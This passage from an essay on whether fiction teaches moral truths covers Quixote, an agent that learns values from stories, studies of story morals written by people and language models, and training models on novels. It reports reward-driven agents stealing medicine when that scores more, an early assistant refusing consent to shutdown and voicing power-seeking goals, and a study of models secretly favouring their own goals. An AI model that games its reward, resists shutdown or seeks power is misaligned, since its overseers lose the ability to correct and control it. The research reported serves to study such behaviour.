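A further objection is that, even if *Howards End* clarifies what imagination is, perhaps no one has it. Berger and Alfano (2016), in *Virtue, Situationism, and the Cognitive Value of Art*, take this objection from psychologists who think that circumstances influence behaviour much more than we suppose. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked seminary students to prepare a short talk and then sent them to another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped on the ground. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late.

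Only about forty students took part, and most psychologists now think character and circumstances both matter. But if a small thing like being late can make such a difference, a novelist who gives each character a fixed amount of a virtue may mislead readers about real people by giving them clear ideas of traits that hardly anyone has.

Carroll replied to this kind of objection in 2013. According to Berger and Alfano, he says that novels can show how a person with a certain character *would* act, even if few people have that character, and so give readers a model to aim for and a standard to judge themselves by. This fits his original argument, since a concept can be clear even if nothing fits it exactly, as with the geometer's concept of a perfect circle. But it leaves him with a smaller claim, because a reader who has learned what perfect considerateness would be still doesn't know what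 to expect from her neighbours.

Berger and Alfano prefer to say that literature teaches how character and circumstances combine to produce what people do. Forster's novel fits their account well. Margaret remarks that she and the Wilcoxes "stand upon money as upon islands", and the novel repeatedly shows how much easier it is to be thoughtful when one has money. But readers can't find out how far money affects real people's thoughtfulness by consulting their concepts, so the no-evidence argument still applies to lessons of this kind.

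It even applies to part of Plato's story. Glaucon also predicts that a just man with the ring would soon behave like the shepherd, but he has no evidence for this except the story and his low opinion of people.

### What Henry ought to have done

The seminary students show another limit to Carroll's reply. Darley and Batson had asked some of them to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest passes an injured man and a stranger stops to help. The parable is a small wheel of virtue, and the students could presumably have said what the priest lacked. But they were no more likely to stop to help than the students who were going to talk about careers.

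Failing to act on what one knows is different from not knowing it, so this result doesn't refute Carroll, who claims only that readers gain knowledge. But readers can also sort the characters correctly without knowing what any of them should have done. They may agree that Henry's treatment of Leonard shows a lack of imagination, yet not know whether he should have found Leonard another job, paid him compensation, or only apologised. Henry believed what he said about the company, but he had also urged that Leonard leave it at once. Helen tries to give Leonard five thousand pounds, a large part of her capital, and readers who agree about how generous she is may still disagree about whether she should.

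Carroll could answer that words like "cruel" and "considerate" are evaluative. Seeing that an act is cruel already involves seeing a reason against it, so a reader who learns to recognise a kind of cruelty she had overlooked has learned something about what she ought not to do. This seems right, but it gives her only one more reason to weigh, and in hard cases people already recognise several reasons and disagree about which is strongest.

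*Bleak House* also has a wheel of virtue, for charity. Besides Mrs Jellyby, there is Mrs Pardiggle, who marches into a brickmaker's cottage to lecture his family on religion and makes her furious sons give away their pocket money. Neither woman pays much attention to the people in front of her, but Esther does, and she comforts the brickmaker's wife when her baby dies. A reader who compares the three may come to see that charity requires attention to the people one is helping, as well as energy and good intentions. She could learn that without taking Dickens's word for anything. But the reader would still not know whether Mrs Jellyby, if she had paid proper attention to everyone concerned, should have spent her mornings on her children or on Africa.

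## The pharmacy stories: a machine that learns what everyone already knows

A reader who compares Esther with Mrs Jellyby already knows that children need looking after and that customers pay for what they take from a shop. A computer program that acts on its own, called an agent, lacks this knowledge unless somebody supplies it. In February 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* that agents could learn such things from stories. They named their system Quixote, after Cervantes's novel.

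The stories were about errands such as fetching a prescription, and no adult would learn anything from them. The work is mainly of historical interest now, because today's language models can describe a trip to the pharmacy without this kind of training. But Quixote is simple enough that we can see exactly what it learned from the stories, which is much harder with a language model or a human reader.

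### From an errand to a reward

Quixote relies on reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the highest total. The reward is its training signal, meaning whatever changes its behaviour during training. Normally a programmer decides what earns reward, but Quixote works it out from stories:

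1. Many people write a short account of the same errand. Riedl's earlier system Scheherazade collected accounts like these, and it asked for only one event and one verb in each sentence, according to DARPA's *sociocultural training*, a page from the American defence agency that funded the research.
2. Software groups sentences that mean roughly the same, so that "John paid the cashier" and "John gave her the money" count as one event. It discards sentences that fit no group.
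3. The software works out which events come before which, and which never occur in the same story. This gives it a plot graph, a kind of flow chart of the errand.
4. It arranges all the stories that the graph allows into a branching tree, which the agent uses to keep track of how far it has got. Without the tree, an agent that earned reward for entering a building might go in and out for ever.
5. The agent earns reward whenever it performs the next event on one of the branches. An event that occurs in more of the stories earns more.
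6. The agent practises the errand in a simulation, where it also finds the steps that the storytellers left out, such as which way to walk.

### Why the agent steals

Riedl and Harrison tested the idea in a simple simulated town called Pharmacy World, which has a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home, preferably a strong drug that requires a prescription. It can ask the person behind the counter for money and drugs, or just take them.

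Harrison and Riedl (2016) explain in *Towards Learning From Stories* that an agent rewarded only for getting the medicine will tend to steal it, because stealing takes the fewest actions. If bringing the medicine home earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1, an agent that pays for the medicine and takes 30 steps ends up with 20 points, while one that steals it and takes 14 steps ends up with 36. The programmer forgot to specify that customers pay, because no human assistant would need to be told.

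With Quixote, the agent earned up to 10 points for each event that continued a story and lost 1 point for anything else. Suppose the honest trip contains eight such events, from leaving the house to coming home, and that all the stories include them. The agent then earns 80 points and loses 22 for its other steps, which leaves 58. The thief earns 10 points for leaving the house, but then goes straight to the pharmacy, which no story does, and loses 13 points on the way there and back. He finishes on minus 3. (The step counts are invented, but the 10 and the 1 are the values that the researchers used.)

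Quixote therefore has no specific penalty for theft. An agent loses one point for stealing, the same as for taking a step to the left, and it behaves honestly only because honest behaviour earns more.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl removed single events from the tree to imitate software that had failed to match part of a story to anything the agent could do. The agent still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it stole when they removed "withdraw money" or either of the events for buying drugs. Asking for the drugs and then buying them took two steps, while picking them up took one, so without a reward for buying, the agent lost one point less by stealing.

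The researchers also let software match events to actions by how similar their wording was. It matched "buy strong drugs" both to purchasing the drugs and to picking them up, so both actions earned reward. Because purchasing took an extra step, the agent stole again unless the researchers made the reward for purchasing high enough to make up for that step.

### What the experiments found

The project's announcement and later press reports describe stories collected from a crowd. In the published pharmacy experiments, though, the researchers wrote the material themselves. They drew a plot graph of thirteen events, which produced 213 slightly different stories. These experiments tested whether rewards based on stories could guide an agent, but not whether a crowd's stories would contain the right things.

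The agent practised the errand 200,000 times, and its final behaviour always matched one of the stories. It went to the clinic for a prescription, then to the bank, then to the pharmacy, where it paid. A quarter of the time, a medical examination didn't produce a prescription, and the agent then tried the doctor's office. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug. The researchers had included that drug because otherwise an agent without a prescription could have finished the task only by stealing.

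Harrison and colleagues also showed people replays of two agents at a time and asked which acted more like a human. Eighty-three people made 199 comparisons. Of the two other agents, one earned reward only for bringing drugs home, and the researchers based the second on how three human players did the errand.

| Quixote's agent compared with | Quixote's more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equally humanlike |
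|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rewarded only for the drugs | 74 | 20 | 14 |
| Agent based on human players | 14 | 42 | 35 |

The first row suggests that the stories helped. The second has a fairly innocent explanation, since the human players kept trying for a prescription before doing anything else, while Quixote's agent stopped at the bank because it was on the way. People's answers were also rather noisy. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote's agent and the human one did exactly the same things, yet 12 of the 33 people who compared them still thought one was more humanlike. Besides, judging which agent is more humanlike is not the same as judging which behaves better, since many people steal.

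The journalist Keats gives a more flattering account in *Designing a Moral Machine*. He says that Riedl reported a success rate of over 90 per cent, and that the agent worked out how to commit "Robin Hood crimes", stealing medicine when the need was urgent and it was short of money. Keats compares this to the human capacity to break rules for a higher moral purpose. The scoring in Pharmacy World suggests a more mundane explanation. An agent of this kind steals whenever stealing earns more points. In the published experiments, it stole when nobody was ill or poor and the researchers had only deleted an event.

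### Sixty bank robberies

Later that year, Harrison and Riedl (2016) did use crowdsourced stories in another paper, *Learning From Stories*. Sixty people recruited online each described how they thought a bank robbery would go, with a robber called John and a bank teller called Sally. In one story, John shows Sally his gun, demands the money and leaves with it, and the police then catch him.

The researchers first trained the characters without stories. When any ending earned reward, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When John's escape with the money earned reward, he walked in, opened the cash register himself and left without dealing with Sally. With rewards based on the stories, the characters acted out a robbery that matched one of the plots. When the software matched words too loosely, John earned reward for one event after another by showing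 Sally his gun, even for "John sees Sally".

The aim was innocent, since the researchers wanted to create believable characters for video games. But the result is awkward for the claim that Quixote teaches values, because the same method taught one agent to pay for medicine and another to rob a bank in the usual way. Each agent learned how people expect a certain kind of event to go, and the researchers chose whether that event was an errand or a crime.

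### Trivial to whom?

Stolnitz thought that readers of *Oedipus the King* had already learned its lesson "simply by living and learning". Quixote's agent has no such experience, and Riedl gives this as the reason for using stories. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), a radio interview, he says that robots "don't have an entire lifetime to grow up". The banality argument assumes that readers already know what a story teaches, and this is false of Quixote's agent, which does not already know that customers pay.

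The pharmacy stories help because they are banal. Riedl (2016) points out in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that people leave out of their stories whatever they expect their audience to know. A newspaper report of a bank robbery describes what made that robbery unusual, so a machine could read thousands of such reports without finding out what most robberies have in common. Riedl therefore wanted people to write down typical cases that nobody would normally bother to tell. He notes that many children's books do the same by explaining what happens at the doctor's or on the first day of school.

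A lesson like "pride and prejudice keep people apart" may be too obvious for an adult, which is the usual complaint about novels, but it is far too advanced for a learner that doesn't know people pay for medicine. Austen never explains that sort of thing because her readers already knew it. Riedl adds that a reader can sometimes infer what is normal from a story about something going wrong, but that is easier for someone who already knows roughly what to expect.

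So triviality depends on the learner, as it did for the fifteen-year-old reading Sophocles. Stolnitz could still ask whether the agent has learned a truth at all. Its training gives it estimates of how much reward will follow each action, and when the researchers deleted the reward for buying, it stole. A child who knows that people pay for things still knows it when nobody praises her for paying. The agent seems to have acquired something closer to a habit than to knowledge, so the case refutes one premise of the banality argument without showing that stories teach moral truths.

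### What the storytellers share

The stories are useful to the agent because it has no other experience to learn from, but this also means it cannot check them. A person who read the sixty robbery stories would know that robbing banks is wrong, and might suspect that the writers got their ideas from films.

When the interviewer suggested that Riedl was putting his own moral values into the robot, Riedl answered that they would be the values of "whomever we choose to tell the stories". He was not very worried about bad examples, because machine learning picks up whatever occurs most often, which he thought tends to be what a society cherishes. In a longer transcript of the interview, he also argued against picking out the good stories by hand, because the people choosing them might accidentally reinforce some kinds of behaviour.

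Counting protects the agent from one eccentric storyteller, but not from a mistake that most storytellers share. Suppose sixty white residents of Montgomery, Alabama, had described an ordinary bus ride in 1950, including who sat where. Many would have described Black passengers giving up their seats to white ones, and Quixote would have attached a high reward to that event. If one writer had included a passenger who refused to stand, the software might well have discarded the sentence because it resembled nothing in the other accounts.

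The no-evidence argument is fairly weak against the pharmacy stories as descriptions. John is fictional, but people who have often been to a pharmacy are good witnesses to what customers do there. Their experience does not show that customers ought to do it. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that several move from what people do to what they should do. They name eleven whose systems judge new situations as right or wrong, although the researchers said they were working in descriptive or applied ethics. Vida and colleagues object that such judgements have no normative justification. The move is usually harmless for queues and cash registers, because the customs are good, but the agent cannot tell a good custom from a bad one.

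### From errands to literature

Riedl hoped eventually to give machines all of a culture's fiction and have them work out its values. But he told the Atlanta radio station WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that the stories he was using had clear right and wrong answers, and that AI could not yet really understand novels and films. Georgia Tech's announcement of the research (2016) quotes him calling Quixote a "primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning.

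Success with the pharmacy stories is very little evidence that the larger plan would work. People wrote these stories to describe normal conduct, in sentences simple enough for the software, and the characters have no motives worth discussing. Quixote also keeps only what many stories have in common. If it treated novels this way, it would discard most of what makes them worth reading. *Crime and Punishment*, for example, would lose Raskolnikov's murder of a pawnbroker to test a theory, because few other characters do anything similar.

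According to the announcement, Quixote rewards an agent for acting like the protagonist of a story. This is sensible when the protagonist is John waiting in a queue, but the protagonist of *Crime and Punishment* is Raskolnikov, a murderer. A reader needs some moral judgement to see which parts of his conduct to avoid, and the machine was supposed to get that judgement from the stories. Cervantes's Don Quixote is a warning about this method, because he reads too many romances, copies their heroes and attacks windmills that he mistakes for giants.

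*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), by other researchers, raises the more practical objection that stories may lack the detail needed for complex behaviour such as driving a car. In 2023 Peng, Cui and colleagues, including Riedl, returned in *Story Shaping* to the problem of rewarding an agent for how it does a task as well as for finishing it. Their agent compares its surroundings with the world of an example story and earns extra reward for making the two more alike.

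*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), which Riedl and Harrison wrote with two colleagues, points out that crowd-written stories are expensive and uses published ones instead. The researchers trained software on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about two boys, to tell good conduct from bad. This was a step towards real fiction, but the strip makes the task easy because Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly. Nobody has labelled the characters in *Middlemarch* this way, and almost all of them would be hard to label as good or bad.

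## Asking people and language models for the moral of a story

Stolnitz himself wrote the sentence "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart," and an admirer of Austen could complain that he made it dull to suit his argument. Computer scientists have since collected thousands of similar sentences from people who had probably never heard of Stolnitz, in order to test how well software understands stories. We can also use these collections to examine whether the lessons people take from stories are as banal as he claimed.

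### Four cows

In a story from one of these collections, four cows graze together, so tigers and lions can't kill them. Then the cows quarrel and split up, and a tiger and a lion kill them one at a time. The moral is "Unity is strength."

Guan, Liu and Huang (2022) describe the collection, called STORAL, in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*. It contains 4,209 Chinese stories and 1,779 English ones from websites that publish moral tales, each with its moral. The researchers set four tasks for the language software of the time:

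- Choose a story's moral from five candidates. The other four came from stories on different topics.
- Choose between the moral and a version with one word changed to its opposite, such as "unity is weakness".
- Write a moral for a story.
- Write a story for a moral, given the opening sentence and a few phrases from the original.

People then judged whether the software's morals and stories fitted, and judged the original human-written ones in the same way.

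| Task | Best program (Chinese / English) | People (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from five morals | 73% / 67% correct | 95% / 96% correct |
| Choose between a moral and its reversal | 90% / 83% correct | 98% / 99% correct |
| Write a moral | 36% / 67% fitted | 86% / 88% fitted |
| Write a story | 11% / 57% fitted | 96% / 93% fitted |

In one story, a deer keeps frightening an owl until the owl stands up to it. The software's attempts at a moral included "The deer loves to scare owls", which isn't a moral, and "It's good to be scared", which is the opposite of the story's point. The programs were tiny compared with today's language models, so these failures are out of date.

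Guan and colleagues trained a program to choose between morals and their reversals without showing it the stories, and it was right about 72 per cent of the time. They suspect that the automatic word changes gave some answers away, and that the program had also learned what people generally count as good behaviour. The second explanation, if right, supports Stolnitz's banality argument, since nobody needs to read about the cows to know that unity is usually better than disunity.

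The researchers then rewrote a hundred morals by hand. They changed "Unity is strength" to say that everyone can be powerful enough alone, and the program that wasn't given the stories did no better than chance. The rewritten moral is also a platitude. Proverbs often come in opposing pairs, such as "Many hands make light work" and "Too many cooks spoil the broth", and a person who knows both may still not know which applies to her. Perhaps a story could help her decide, but this experiment doesn't support that. A stronger program that was given the stories chose the wrong moral about two times in three.

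STORAL is also a poor sample of what people learn from stories in general. The websites published these tales because they had morals, and the researchers told annotators to remove anything about particular characters, such as "just like the beautiful girl in the story". Every moral therefore had to resemble Stolnitz's general sentence rather than his sentence about Hertfordshire.

### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

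Wu and Piper (2026) asked about novels instead in *Lessons Without Borders?* They chose one novel from each of fourteen countries, including Chico Buarque's *Leite Derramado* from Brazil and *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly* from Korea. They took each novel's plot summary from Wikipedia and machine-translated it into all fourteen languages. Three people wrote down the central lesson of each summary in each language, for a total of 588 human morals. The researchers recruited people who were fluent in the language and lived in the right region, and checked that they understood the summary.

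They then asked seven language models for morals of the same summaries. Each model had to answer as a native speaker who had grown up in the relevant country, so that any cultural differences could show. The two strongest, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for newer models.

To compare two morals, the researchers used programs that turn a sentence into a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If we treat each list as a direction in space, the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar the sentences are. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For morals of the same story, the averages were:

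| Morals compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and Gemini, same language | 0.47 |
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini's own morals, different languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's own morals, different languages | 0.68 |

Both models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. Wu and Piper think the models produced something like an average of human answers, which would explain the result, since an average answer is closer to most people's answers than those answers are to one another. The models' answers also varied much less between languages than people's did, even though the researchers had told the models which country to imagine.

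People who shared a language agreed only about 0.01 more than people who didn't. So most of the disagreement seems to be between individuals rather than cultures, although three people per summary is too few to detect subtle cultural differences.

In a second survey, people from the same fourteen groups read summaries of five of the novels and made about 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, without knowing who had written them. They strongly preferred morals written for the story they had read and slightly preferred those from their own culture. In every comparison, they preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, possibly because its sentences were more polished. They also sometimes chose a moral written for a different novel, which suggests that some morals are general enough to fit almost any story.

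The researchers also had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with any of ten basic values it expressed, such as security, benevolence or power. GPT-4o found none of these values in 36 per cent of the human morals, compared with under 3 per cent of the models' morals. Gemini found none in only about 5 per cent of the human morals, so the exact figures are unreliable. But under both sets of labels, people's answers expressed these values less often than the models' did. Many human answers, like Stolnitz's sentence about pride and prejudice, may not have been moral claims.

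### What the morals are like

One of the fourteen novels is *De Cock en een strop voor Bobby*, a Dutch detective story. Wu and Piper print one moral for it by a human reader in each language, translated into English. A Czech reader wrote that "Even an old hand can make a mistake", and an Egyptian and a Japanese reader wrote almost the same thing. A French reader thought the lesson was that some truths are better not revealed. A Dutch reader wrote, "Justice sometimes operates outside the legal system."

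The Czech reader's moral is banal, since no adult believes that experience makes people infallible. Someone could act on it by checking an expert's work, but couldn't tell from it when checking is worth the trouble. Three of the fourteen readers came up with it independently, which is quite good agreement for this novel.

The Dutch reader's moral is less familiar, and a strict believer in the rule of law would deny it. But the word "sometimes" makes it weak in the way Stolnitz complained about. It is also risky to act on without knowing when to go outside the law. Only a Swedish reader came close to agreeing, with a remark about a policeman who commits crimes to protect someone he loves. The models produced similarly hedged morals, and nine of Gemini's fourteen for this novel contain "sometimes".

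Fables do better on some of these questions. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 fables, with morals from their original authors or translators, for a test called *MORABLES*. In one, a crane pulls a bone out of a wolf's throat and asks for the reward he promised. The wolf replies that she should be grateful to have got her head out of his mouth unharmed. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

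The crane could act on this next time, and it isn't obviously true, since plenty of people have grown rich serving wicked rulers. It is harder to know whether readers would arrive at it themselves, because people who took the test only had to choose it over four wrong answers, one of which was that nothing is more valuable than liberty. A reader without a list might decide that the crane should have asked for payment in advance, which is a lesson about bargaining with anyone, not just the wicked.

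Some of what people wrote about the novels was no more interesting than what the models wrote. In *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly*, a hen escapes from a farm, raises a duckling and lets a weasel eat her so that it can feed its young. A German reader concluded that "Fate takes strange paths". GPT-4o's answer in Hungarian was that selfless love and a willingness to make sacrifices matter more than survival. Many people would dispute that, and believing it could change how someone acts.

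### One story, several lessons

Stolnitz's argument is easiest to state if each novel has a single lesson that we can write down and judge banal. Wu and Piper's readers disagreed too much to support that assumption. Readers can draw different lessons even from a fable. In Aesop's story of the ant and the grasshopper, a hard-working ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper that has saved none. Wu and Piper point out that one reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share it.

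Marcuzzo and colleagues met the same difficulty when they checked their fables. They asked two people to choose the best moral for each from a list, and some fables still remained ambiguous. They also replaced morals that reflected outdated values with new ones that still fitted the story. The fables' wording didn't change, so the new morals must have come partly from the researchers' views about right and wrong.

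Some researchers now use methods that allow for disagreement about a story's moral. In *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs*, Piper (2025) had models write morals for more than 9,000 novels, again from plot summaries, and randomly varied the wording of the request because the morals themselves varied. *Social Story Frames* (2025), which deals with stories posted online, treats a story's moral as whatever many readers in a particular online community would take it to be.

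This disagreement weakens Stolnitz's banality argument but strengthens his no-evidence argument by roughly as much. He can't show that a novel has nothing to teach by stating its moral in one dull sentence, since another reader may find a better one. But if readers of the same story conclude both that hard work is rewarded and that the rich should share, the story alone can't justify either belief.

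The similarity scores are also a poor guide to how far readers agree. Such programs often give high scores to sentences that share most of their words but contradict each other. Nearly all of GPT-4o's morals for the Dutch novel mention justice, which makes them look more alike. Yet its Arabic answer, that justice "must always be pursued through fair and legal means", contradicts its Swedish one, which allows for "taking the law into one's own hands".

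### A question that invites a maxim

People who are asked for the moral of a story know to give a short, general answer that leaves out the characters. Children have to learn this. Wu and Piper cite a 2008 study of children's television by Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta called *Be kind to three-legged dogs*, after the literal way children understood a programme's lesson. An adult who gave that answer would seem to have missed the point, although it is more specific advice than most of the morals in these collections.

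Wu and Piper's method made the answers even more general. The researchers used GPT-4o to correct the grammar of the morals people wrote, remove phrases such as "the story shows that", and keep only the first sentence of each answer. If a reader began with a maxim and then explained in later sentences how the novel complicated it, the explanation would have been cut. The researchers also told the models, but not the people, to express values that were "important and widely accepted in your culture". That may be one reason why the models' morals covered a narrower range of values.

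The language of the request could change the answer considerably. *Leite Derramado* is narrated by a very old man in hospital, who looks back on his family's decline and his jealousy of his wife. When Wu and Piper asked Gemini in English for a moral in Arabic, it answered, "Money and status fade away, but good deeds and a good reputation remain." When they made the request in Arabic, it answered that the real tragedy is a man telling the story of his losses without seeing his own part in them, which is much closer to literary criticism. The difference between these two answers could be chance, but they found that requests in the local language generally led to longer morals with more detail from the story. Those morals also scored lower for similarity to what people had written. This kind of score favours bland answers, because a moral with little detail from the story is more likely to resemble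 what other readers write.

The readers in this study also saw only summaries of 300 to 500 words. If readers learn from novels by misjudging someone like Wickham, or by comparing characters over hundreds of pages, people who have read only a summary will not have learned the lesson. The results fit Stolnitz's view that plots reduce to platitudes, but most cognitivists could accept that.

None of these studies tested the banality argument directly. To do that, researchers would have to ask people whether they believed a moral before they read the story, and again some weeks afterwards. In Wu and Piper's second survey, people chose the moral that better captured a lesson of the story, but nobody asked them whether it was true. Lamarque and Olsen would say that these people were choosing a thematic statement, whether or not it was true. People and models can also name a moral without being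 influenced by it. Writing a moral for a summary doesn't change a model the way training it on novels would.

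## Language models trained on novels: fiction without the fictive stance

Developers have often trained language models on text that includes thousands of novels. Riedl asked his storytellers for one event per sentence, but nobody simplifies the novels, so a model trained on *Bleak House* gets the whole text, including Mrs Jellyby's opinions and Krook's death by spontaneous combustion.

### Predicting the next word

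Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define the loss on a passage like this:

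loss = the sum, over all its tokens, of −log p(token | preceding tokens)

Suppose the text so far is "Happy families are all" and the next token is "alike". If the model gives "alike" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6, and training makes "alike" more probable after those words.

Training updates a language model's parameters by the same rule whether the text is a novel or a textbook. The rule doesn't take into account whether the author asserted a sentence or only invited readers to imagine it. For example, it applies equally to Dickens's account of Krook's death by spontaneous combustion in *Bleak House* and a coroner's report on a house fire.

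A model can still infer the genre from the context, because this improves its predictions. After a page about a man who burned to ashes in his chair, the likely next words depend on whether the page comes from a Victorian novel or a medical journal. If a user later asks whether people can burst into flames, a good model will probably give the kind of answer found in the journal, because the question resembles the contexts in which such answers appear.

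Picking up the genre is a little like taking the fictive stance, but it does less. Lamarque and Olsen's reader recognises that Dickens wants her to make believe, and she can keep what she imagines separate from what she believes. A model that has picked up the genre predicts novels better, but nothing in the loss requires it to keep the content of novels out of its other predictions. It has plenty of non-fiction about fires to draw on, but much less about some other subjects. For most of the twentieth century, for instance, people who wrote about conversations with intelligent machines were usually writing science fiction.

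The no-assertion claim therefore matters much less for a model than for a human reader, because a model in training does not rely on anyone's testimony. Tolstoy's sentence about happy families changes the model's parameters whether or not he asserted it, and the same sentence would not have more influence because an essayist did assert it. Sidney's defence may clear the poet of lying, but it does not protect a learner that can be influenced by sentences nobody affirms. Human readers also pick up false facts from stories, but they can at least ask whether the author meant to inform them.

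### What novels add to an encyclopedia

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, tested what difference novels make by training two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. They trained the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, mostly popular genres such as romance and fantasy. BERT doesn't predict the next word but fills in a hidden one from the words on both sides, so the results may not carry over exactly to models like ChatGPT. These were the models' scores on text they had not seen in training:

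| Hidden words guessed correctly | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| In Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| In novels | 54% | 66% |

The second model gained about one bit per word on novels, so it typically gave the right word about twice the probability the first model did. Even on Wikipedia, it did better with about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "know" and "want". It did worse with names such as "Michelle", perhaps partly because it had been trained on less of Wikipedia.

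Roland and So had the models generate sentences. The Wikipedia model produced statements about elections, hockey fixtures and birds' nests. About half of the sentences from the model trained on novels contained dialogue, including one in which somebody promises to blame someone "for dating people and killing the culprits". Roland and So also looked for the passages in novels that this model predicted much better than the Wikipedia model did. All of the top fifty showed characters dealing with one another, usually at a turning point in the story. In one, from a romance by Christina Tetreault, a man clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue".

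This is closer to what many cognitivists say readers gain, practice in working out what other people want, than to the maxims Stolnitz extracted from novels. But Roland and So measured how well the models predicted words, and a model can predict novels well without being right about people. In a romance, a clenched jaw reliably means anger because the author has decided that it does, but real people also clench their jaws when they have toothache.

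### Why developers want novels

Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, describes how Meta trained its Llama models on pirated book collections. In internal messages, employees called one collection a "medium-high legal risk" but described books as "actually more important than web data". Another of the collections, Books3, contained roughly 60,000 works of fiction, from books by Nobel Prize winners to self-published erotica and Dungeons & Dragons novels. Yet models trained on all this still struggle to write a good long novel, which Elkins calls the "AI-Fiction Paradox".

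She explains the second half of the paradox by what a good plot requires. Events should surprise readers as they happen but seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter comes as a shock, but on a second reading we can see that Wickham was evasive from the start. A model that writes a novel one token at a time has to write the early chapters before it has produced the ending that would give their details meaning.

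Her explanation of the first half is more speculative. She proposes that novels contain unusually many things that are hard to learn elsewhere. An encyclopedia tends to give only the outcome, while novels show how a feeling leads to an action and its social consequences, show people discovering that they were wrong, and follow many characters who each know only part of what is going on.

This is plausible, and it fits Roland and So's results. But two thirds of Books3 was non-fiction, and Elkins accepts that the court records don't show whether Meta gained anything from fiction in particular. The range of the collection does suggest that developers weren't choosing novels for their literary merit, let alone their moral wisdom. If they had wanted only great novels, they could have used *Jane Eyre* and thousands of others for free.

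Even if Elkins is right, her argument is about how people behave, not how they ought to behave. A model could learn everything on her list and still be no more moral than Wickham, who uses his understanding of people to deceive them. Elkins worries that a model with a novelist's command of emotion would be good at manipulating people.

Novels also probably don't give a model an accurate picture of behaviour. Stolnitz objected that we could not learn from a single novel how many proud and prejudiced couples stay apart. Thousands of romances are closer to a survey, but a skewed one because, as Elkins points out, readers of a romance know from the beginning that the couple will end up together. A model trained on them would learn that pride and prejudice hardly ever keep attractive people apart.

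### Hal asks for reasons

Researchers have better evidence that stories influence how a model behaves. Grosse and colleagues, many of whom worked at Anthropic, studied an early version of the company's AI assistant. When someone told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down, it replied that it did not, because it enjoyed "living and learning".

To find out which training passages had contributed most to this answer, the researchers used a mathematical approximation called an influence function. It estimates how much more probable the answer would become if a given passage had slightly more weight in training. Finding out directly would have meant retraining the model many times with different passages added.

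For a model with 52 billion parameters, the passage that most influenced its answer was a scene from a science fiction novel. The crew of a spaceship are about to leave their computer, Hal, behind. Hal says it is sorry that they can't stay and asks for some of the reasons, in order of importance. The next most influential passage described a man dying of thirst in a desert. For a much smaller model, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. Grosse and colleagues found no passage that the larger model had copied, and concluded that it was imitating a kind of behaviour rather than particular sentences.

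They also studied two other answers. In one, the assistant planned to make paperclips until the world's resources ran out, and in the other it said that its goal was to gain power. The passages that influenced these answers were almost all from articles about the dangers of advanced AI. One explained that a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch, since it can't fetch coffee if it is off. Its writer was asserting this as a warning and giving reasons, whereas the novelist asserted nothing about Hal. Yet both seem to have made the model more likely to imitate the machine described, so neither the difference between assertion and fiction nor the author's purpose mattered much here.

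This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Influence functions are approximate, and the researchers could search only part of the training text. They also analysed models before the further training that turns them into assistants. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) raises the objection that this later training changes a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to attribute any of it to stories. To answer this objection, researchers would have to change the training text and see how the model's behaviour changes.

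### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained one on 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including passages about villains such as Hal. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. These documents included news articles, textbook chapters, film plots and passages of science fiction.

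The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The documents covered only some of these situations.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
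| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

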